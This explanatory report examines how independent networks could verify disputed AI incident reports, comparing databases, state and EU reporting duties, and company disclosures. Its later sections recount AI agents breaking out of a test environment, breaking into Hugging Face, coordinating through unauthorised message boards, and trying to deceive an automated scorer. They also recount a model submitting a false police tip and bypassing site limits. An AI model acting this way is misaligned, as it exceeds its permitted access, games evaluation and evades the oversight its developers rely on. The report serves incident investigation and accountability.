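# Designing independent networks to verify and adjudicate AI incident reports

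## What has to be established when an AI incident is disputed

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. The company that built the system, the company that ran it, the people harmed and outside researchers often give different accounts of what happened. Few institutions have both the access to find out who is right and enough standing for others to accept the answer. A verification network would try to fill that gap by having several separate organisations check incident reports under shared rules. Journalists, drug regulators and air accident investigators have long checked disputed reports, and how much of their practice applies to AI incidents depends on what the parties disagree about.

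In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out) had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), published by the news site Omni on 14 October, summarised the claim that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited material and that many hundreds of days of work were permanently lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and a postponed premiere but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

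Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that TV4 had then investigated and concluded that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so TV4 lost only editing time, but the premiere was delayed from November to 2027.

Many readers will have seen only the first version, that an AI agent deleted the season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, published on 15 October, mentioned the AI agent in its headline and gave TV4's finding of "the human factor" further down. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) stated as fact that an agent had wiped the season, under a subheading that gave TV4's explanation.

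TV4's account is probably right, because a named executive stands behind it and a broadcaster has little to gain from admitting that a person deleted a season and that the backup did not work. But that is a guess about motives. TV4 commissioned the show and investigated its own mishap, and Priestley's article mentions no server logs or outside examiner. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reports of agent incidents and counted this as one of two that conflicted with their sources, but for this one they cite the Tom's Hardware article, which relays TV4's account.

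### Reports, incidents and near misses

An incident report is a set of claims about an incident, and they remain claims however many outlets repeat them. Verification means checking each factual claim against evidence. Adjudication here means weighing the evidence and giving a reasoned finding when the evidence conflicts or experts interpret it differently. It does not include ruling on legal liability. TV4 did some verification of its own, but nobody has publicly adjudicated between TV4 and *Aftonbladet*'s sources.

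A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the backup in the Swedish case had worked, the same deletion might have wasted an afternoon, and most people would have called it a near miss if they had heard of it at all.

Whether near misses count as incidents depends on the definition used. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a US nonprofit, includes them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, excludes near misses. Its definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly lead to harm, which can be injury,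 disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* classifies events that could lead to such harm separately, as "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's definition of an incident with several others.

In one early labelling of entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Counting near misses as well as actual harm raises the total from 41 to 56, an increase of more than a third. The unclear group is the largest, so in this sample the missing facts mattered more than whether the definition of an incident included near misses.

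People and software can classify the same event differently even when they use the same definition. In 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister gave a speech containing a quotation that an AI tool had made up, and later apologised. The OECD runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles, and its entry for this event, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025), contains two opposite assessments. The monitor recorded realised harm to an individual based on one article, but no harm based on another that focused on the apology. Whether harm occurred is a question of fact, but the monitor's assessment depended on what each journalist had chosen to stress.

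The two definitions also differ on whether alleged harm counts, which matters more for disputed cases. The Swedish television story met the AI Incident Database's definition on the day it appeared, because someone alleged harm and implicated an AI system. It meets the OECD's only if an AI system contributed to the loss, which is the point in dispute. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database records public allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim in them. The database also asks contributors to submit an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies. That policy is sensible for an archive, but it means that others have to verify the claims.

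Even the looser rule excludes some reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that failed the database's test because nothing had yet happened. The editors came to call these "issues". An example is a known product flaw that has not hurt anyone or come close to doing so.

A verification network should label incidents and near misses separately. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. Legal reporting duties also differ on whether harm must already have occurred. Near misses reveal hazards before they cause harm, but they are hard to verify. Logs don't record what would have happened if the backup had failed or the operator had looked away, so the checker has to judge that.

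### Five claims inside one report

A full report of an incident, such as an AI agent deleting the season, makes at least five claims, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What a fact-finder can settle without deciding liability |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | State of the server or database, storage logs, backups, messages from the day | All of it |
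| A particular system, run by a particular party, did it (attribution) | Account names, access keys, the vendor's session records, times of commands | All of it, if the records survive |
| A particular cause produced it | Instructions, the outputs the agent saw, its permissions, tests with the suspected cause removed | The chain of events and how likely each cause is |
| A certain amount of harm followed | Recovered files, length of the outage, hours of rework, customers' accounts | The kind and size of the loss, but not the compensation due |
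| Someone could have prevented it | Access settings, earlier warnings, backup tests, contracts | Who had the means and the knowledge, but not who had the legal duty |

In the Swedish case, nobody disputes that the edit is gone. In other cases, it is unclear whether the event happened, since anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot conversation and an agent can report an action it never took. The state of the system afterwards is better evidence than a screenshot or an agent's report.

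The dispute between TV4 and *Aftonbladet*'s sources is almost entirely about whether an AI agent or a person issued the delete command. Server logs would normally show which account issued it, which settles the matter if the agent had its own account. If the agent worked through an employee's account, the log shows the same name whoever acted, and a fact-finder needs session records from the agent's supplier, or traces on the employee's computer, to tell the two apart. TV4's statement contradicts the original report only because it adds to "human error" that no AI was involved. "Human error" alone could include giving an agent permission to delete the only copy of something.

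Parties can agree on which AI system was involved in an incident and still disagree about what caused it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups, in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor and had misinterpreted a routine task. The loss could as easily be blamed on the setup that let a single session reach both the database and every backup. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different fixes.

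An investigator needs records of an incident's context to choose between possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical context, such as what users asked, what the agent did and how its permissions changed, from organisational context, such as documented safeguards and who approved what. Public incident databases seldom contain this material because they depend on voluntary submissions and press coverage, and developers rarely volunteer something as sensitive as an agent's written reasoning.

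Estimates of harm can change after the first reports. In the Swedish case, the whole project was deleted beyond recovery, according to Örn's summary, but within days TV4 said that the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. The OECD's entry on PocketOS records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but how much of such a loss is permanent depends on what the company can later restore. Any finding about harm therefore needs a date and a rule for when the fact-finder will review it.

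Fact-finding comes closest to law when it asks whether an incident could have been prevented. An engineer can check whether a test of the backup would have revealed the fault, but whether the production company owed TV4 such a test depends on contracts and duties of care, which are matters for a court or the parties' lawyers. A fact-finder can report who had the power to stop the event, what each of them knew at the time, and what they would have had to spend or give up to act. Readers and litigants will draw conclusions about blame from such a report, so the fact-finder has reason to word it carefully, but leaving these facts out would lose most of what others could learn from the case.

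Some of the five claims can be true while others are false, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" on a report loses information. On the public evidence, a fair summary of the Swedish case would confirm the deletion and note that the broadcaster denies the attribution to AI and no named source supports it. It would provisionally accept TV4's account of the failed backup, record that the edit was lost but the footage was not, and leave the question of prevention open.

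### The deleted-records case

An invented example can illustrate each step of an investigation. A small firm lets an AI agent, supplied by an outside vendor, maintain its customer database. One morning the customer records are missing. The firm says the agent erased them without being asked, while the vendor says an employee ordered the deletion. Both accept that the records are gone and that the agent ran the command, so the main dispute is over the cause. The vendor holds the session record, which includes everything anyone typed and everything the agent did. The firm holds the database logs, the access settings and an old backup that nobody has yet tried to restore. An employee may have typed something like "clear out the old customers", in which case each side is partly right.

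### Three models from other fields

Fact-checking consortia are groups of newsrooms and specialist fact-checkers that agree on common standards and divide up the claims to check. They assess whether public statements are true, and much of their evidence is public, such as a speech, an official statistic, or a video whose location can be matched against maps. AI incidents differ most in who can access the evidence. In the deleted-records case, the deciding evidence is in private logs held by the two sides of the dispute, and a fact-checker with no legal powers cannot make either side disclose them.

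Medicine has two relevant systems. Pharmacovigilance collects reports of suspected harm from medicines and assesses how likely it is that a drug caused what happened to a patient who took it. In clinical trials, an event adjudication committee has the narrower job of deciding whether a reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. Both systems benefit from a stable product. A given tablet contains the same substance wherever it is sold, so reports from thousands of patients can add up to evidence about one drug. An AI agent's behavior, by contrast, depends on its model version, instructions and permissions, and the vendor may have replaced the version in question before anyone opens the case.

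An accident investigation board is a public body that establishes the causes of accidents and recommends changes to prevent more, but does not punish. Aviation is the usual example. The AI Incident Database cites it in explaining its own criteria, and attributes an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to decades of step-by-step improvement in safety systems and training. The same page notes that aviation has clear definitions, while specialists still argue about what counts as AI. Investigators who arrive at a crash site also generally know that an accident has happened, and soon know which aircraft it was. An AI investigation may have to spend much of its effort establishing whether an incident happened and which system was involved. In the Swedish case, the public argument remained about whether an AI system had been on the server at all.

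## Who checks AI incident reports today

An AI incident report can now go to a database editor, a state agency, a European regulator or the developer itself. None of them routinely checks the report's claims against evidence such as server logs or session records. The European Commission has the strongest powers to do so, because it can demand a developer's documents and appoint independent experts to examine a model, but only for general-purpose models. In the deleted-records case, no organisation would be responsible for reading the vendor's session record and deciding whether the firm's or the vendor's account is right.

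### Public databases

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a copy of the AI Incident Database from 27 July 2026. Most entries start as a news article that someone submits. An editor decides whether the event it describes fits the database's definition of an incident and whether the event already has an entry. If there is already an entry, the editor adds the article to it, so fifty articles about one event count as one incident. Merging also helps readers of disputed cases by putting a company's denial on the same page as the original allegation, but the editor can only compare published accounts.

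The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and its founder Sean McGregor, who handle submissions and maintain the entries. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, and with adding 1,011 reports to existing ones. Anonymous contributors come next, with 156 new incidents. Groups at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine have collected many more incidents that have not yet been entered. Two editors can carefully index allegations at this scale, but they could investigate only a small fraction of them.

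Once an incident is in the database, outside groups can classify it under their own taxonomies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre, contributed a taxonomy focused on harm. Another, by the researcher Nikiforos Pittaras, covers the system's goal, its technical methods and the likely technical failure, and separates known causes from potential ones. The database hosts several taxonomies partly because its incidents vary so much. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping software that defeated a bank-style identity check. An engineer looking for repeated faults would sort these incidents differently from a policy researcher counting injuries.

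Labelling is patchy, however. Chincholikar and Chawla needed severity ratings for 307 incidents but could get only 40 from CSET's labels, so they rated the rest themselves. Labellers also usually work from the same press coverage as the editors, so a label for an incident's cause is an informed interpretation of news reports.

Attribution is also weak. Of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, 398 named only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", and in another 400 Chincholikar and Chawla could not confidently identify the organisation involved. Of the 307 they matched to a US-listed company, 22 involved a company that had only hosted someone else's content or use, or had no evident role. A second coder matched 80 incidents to companies without seeing the first matches and agreed on 82.5% of them. All 14 disagreements were over incidents with more than one candidate company. Disputed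 AI incidents often have several candidates, because a model developer, a tool maker and a customer are all involved.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share what they held, but wrote in the June 2026 note that after eight years this had not happened in the way the founders hoped. Companies know most about why their systems fail, but a claimant's lawyer would demand any frank internal account of a harm in court. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. Companies do keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", and these would often contain the technical evidence that the database lacks.

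Governments have shared information about software security flaws for decades, and most people accept that this serves companies as well as the public. Collecting records of harm is politically harder, which McGregor attributes to the legal liabilities it could add for powerful firms. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on conversations and experience, and nobody has measured how much liability deters sharing. If it is right, a verification network that relies on goodwill will get the least help in cases where someone might sue.

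The OECD's monitor doesn't depend on submissions. Software gathers the news coverage of an event, writes a summary and gives a reason for labelling the event an incident or a hazard. In the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors Under Stress* (2026), the summary of some laboratory findings is tagged "AI generated", and a notice warns readers not to treat the contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. Readers can at least use the stated reasons to spot weak labels, such as the two contradictory ones for the Swedish deputy prime minister's speech. But if the first article about an event is wrong, the monitor has nothing to check it against until another outlet publishes a correction.

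### Legal duties in US states

Laws can require a developer to report incidents that no journalist has heard of. The main reporting duties in the US and the European Union (EU) differ in when reports are due, who receives them and what the recipient may do next.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline | Recipient | Power to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice | The office reviews reports; the Attorney General can sue |
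| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office and the Attorney General enforce the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
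| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 August 2026 on the Act's original timetable | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | National market surveillance authority | The authority can demand documents and sometimes source code |

A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. All three states require developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define the term the same way.

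As worded, three of the definition's four categories require harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or theft of them, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, with catastrophe defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft category until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little new from reports of mass harm.

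Only the fourth category can apply when no harm has occurred. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

An agent doing routine programming work might switch off the software that logs its actions. It might do this because the software keeps crashing and it wants to finish the job, or because it is concealing something. To find out, someone would have to read the agent's written reasoning, check whether it tried to hide the change, and rerun the task with the logging software working. Showing a materially increased risk of catastrophe would require further tests of how often the model does this and what it could do while unobserved. This work would amount to the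 kind of investigation that the report was supposed to prompt.

Arnold and Llerena raise this circularity as a general objection. They doubt that state law covered even the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In practice, the developer decides whether an event qualifies, using evidence that nobody else has. A developer that investigates only briefly may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report, and the state will never see how it reached that conclusion.

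Members of the public can also submit reports in California and New York, but they would rarely have evidence that a model deceived its developer. Completed reports also contain little to test. A New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but it need not include logs.

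In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. After weighing risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, the office or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders will have to rely on the office's annual report to the Legislature, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

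New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can make rules as well as receive reports, so it might later ask for more detail. The office can also accept compliance with federal laws or guidance as an alternative way to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An attorney general who sues over a missing or false report could seek evidence through the courts, but the case would be about whether the developer obeyed the reporting law and might never establish what caused the incident.

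Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a developer has a poor process for handling incidents, but a yearly audit is a slow way to determine what happened in a particular incident.

### The two European duties

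Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much wider than the American one, but it still requires some kind of harm.

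In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found it hard to fit the event into any part of the definition of a serious incident, since nobody had died, no critical infrastructure had stopped and the wiki was dormant. The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. A spokesperson said the Commission was examining the report and in contact with the company.

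A company may have reasons to report an incident even when it doubts that it has to. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis also notes that the Code, unlike the Act, mentions near misses. Signatories must consider them when they reassess their safety frameworks and identify risks, but they have to report only serious incidents. Developers that follow the Code should therefore hold records of near misses that no regulator routinely receives.

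Articles 91 and 92 of the Act give the Commission powers that the American states lack. It can require documents and information from the provider and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could use these powers to test a disputed report, but it decides whether to use them, and they exist to enforce the Act and investigate systemic risks. A victim who disputes a developer's account has no right to an examination.

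Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to judge creditworthiness. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. That test is easier to meet than the one in the fourth American category. The Act also lets the provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which partly solves the problem of having to investigate before reporting.

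Under Article 73, the provider also investigates the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, so an outside examiner should at least find the system intact. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product safety rules, can then ask for documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

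Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, few providers would have to file an Article 73 report before the end of 2027. The vendor in the deleted-records case would probably never have to file one, because looking after a customer database is not a high-risk use.

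### What developers disclose themselves

Developers sometimes publish accounts of incidents that no law requires them to report. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

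Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and, by CBS's date, nine more to tell the police. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the nine days, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident.

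The police checked part of Anthropic's account. Fortune reported that they found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This established that the event had happened and had done little harm. The police learned from Anthropic which model sent the tip and what Anthropic had asked it to do. The tip would not have met the states' definition of a critical safety incident either, since nobody was hurt and the fourth category requires the model to deceive its developer, whereas this model had misled the police.

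Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It sorts the behaviour into four groups: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

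Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is also why it gave less detail about each case. These are good reasons, but without the names, readers cannot ask the organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia police, who did speak publicly, accepted that their own safeguards had limited the impact but still regarded the incident as serious.

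A developer can also overlook incidents in its own records. For a disclosure on 30 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

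Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic chose the search terms and its own model did most of the reading. The missing transcripts were discovered because an outsider was going to see the files, which suggests that preparing for outside review can improve a company's own checks before the reviewer reads anything.

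### Company securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have another reason to disclose, because they must tell investors about events that matter to the business. False statements in their filings carry legal penalties, so a filing that described an AI incident would be a useful check on press accounts. Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often filings describe such incidents in a peer-reviewed study with a plan fixed in advance. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

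Company filings described four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) specifically enough to identify them. For three more, the company reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about a similar technology or kind of harm, and for the other 22 they contained nothing related. Only 84 of the 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm. Chincholikar and Chawla also read the full filings for 40 of the incidents that seemed undisclosed and found no missed disclosures.

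The result does not show that companies broke the law. The test in securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, and an embarrassing chatbot answer may make no difference to a company the size of Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The study also leaves out press releases, earnings calls and company blogs, where some of the incidents may well appear. Because it starts from the database's entries, it measures how often companies mention alleged incidents, whether or not the allegations are true.

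Companies seem more likely to disclose incidents that involve financial losses or legal proceedings. Those disclosed in filings included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, too few to tell whether severity affects disclosure. An investigator could use such filings to check the size of a large loss, but would rarely find a filing about an incident like the deleted customer records.

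## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its private records of what the agents had done. Outsiders rarely see such records after an AI incident, and these researchers also published the terms they worked under and many of their own mistakes. Their work therefore helps show how much independent fact-finders can establish when the company under investigation controls their access.

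### How the story changed in six weeks

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. Although it had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack, it could not tell which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an openly available model without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

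OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on its own network on 19 July led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on the next day, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked out this exchange as a favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for credentials to be revoked.

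Hugging Face could see the attack but could not identify the model behind it, while OpenAI had records of its agents but did not know whom they had attacked. A fact-finder with access to only one company's records might never have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models had caused the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing both, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit security flaws in software. It said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, and that the models had also used accounts on four other services. On 29 July it announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping it check its account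 of the incident, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behaviour.

Hugging Face published its own 23-page post-mortem in late July, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In early August, OpenAI disclosed at a security conference that its agents had been communicating through unauthorised message boards since May.

OpenAI's technical report and the outside report both appeared on 26 August. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91. OpenAI's report covered the longer period and the damage. OpenAI's agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

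OpenAI also listed warnings it had missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack. It acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

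*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a different motive for the attack. It found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, which they had worked out within hours of first contacting one another. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

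The two motives require different remedies. If agents are stealing answers, a developer can hide the answers better. If they are trying to deceive whoever grades them, the developer also has to protect its records and change how it trains the models.

OpenAI partly accepted the correction. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. But it added that many agents were still attacking days after they had the answers, because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI's agreement supports the correction less than an independent finding would, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report and both teams worked from OpenAI's records.

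The reports also differ on at least one detail. OpenAI wrote that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues wrote that it found two working ones. The outside team had no chance to resolve the difference because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include checking it.

### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to spend two days working at its offices, which became six days over three visits. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth about $400,000.

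OpenAI chose the period that the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are reasonable for a report on one attack, but they left out the message boards of May and early June and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. Nearly all the data the investigators received dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one earlier transcript.

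The agreement set seven questions. Six resembled questions in a general proposal METR had already published for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the benchmark.

| Agreed question | Answer from Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
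| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with a warning that only the intended method would count; later, requests from other agents |
| What were the key actions, in order? | A timeline, mostly of 7 to 13 July |
| How did the agents reason? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help them and other agents cheat |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from the automated scorer, with a few attempts to mislead people |
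| Did they collaborate? | Yes; about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; its creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The last question could have helped OpenAI by shifting attention to a flawed benchmark, but the answer is still informative, and OpenAI's own figures support it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

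The agreement put everything else out of scope, including:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

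OpenAI also had the right to redact anything not already public from the investigators' report before publication, except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased others.

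Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so. A statement at the top of the report adds that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without disclosing secrets, and other investigators could easily copy it. But it covers only redactions, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's more general comments on the draft. Readers cannot tell how much those changes softened the report, if at all.

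### The evidence and its gaps

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and after grouping them the investigators counted over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, often very long, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

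An outsider who receives records from a company needs to know what is missing. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI model search the transcripts for each message's author. It matched 93 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and six more to their likely authors. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

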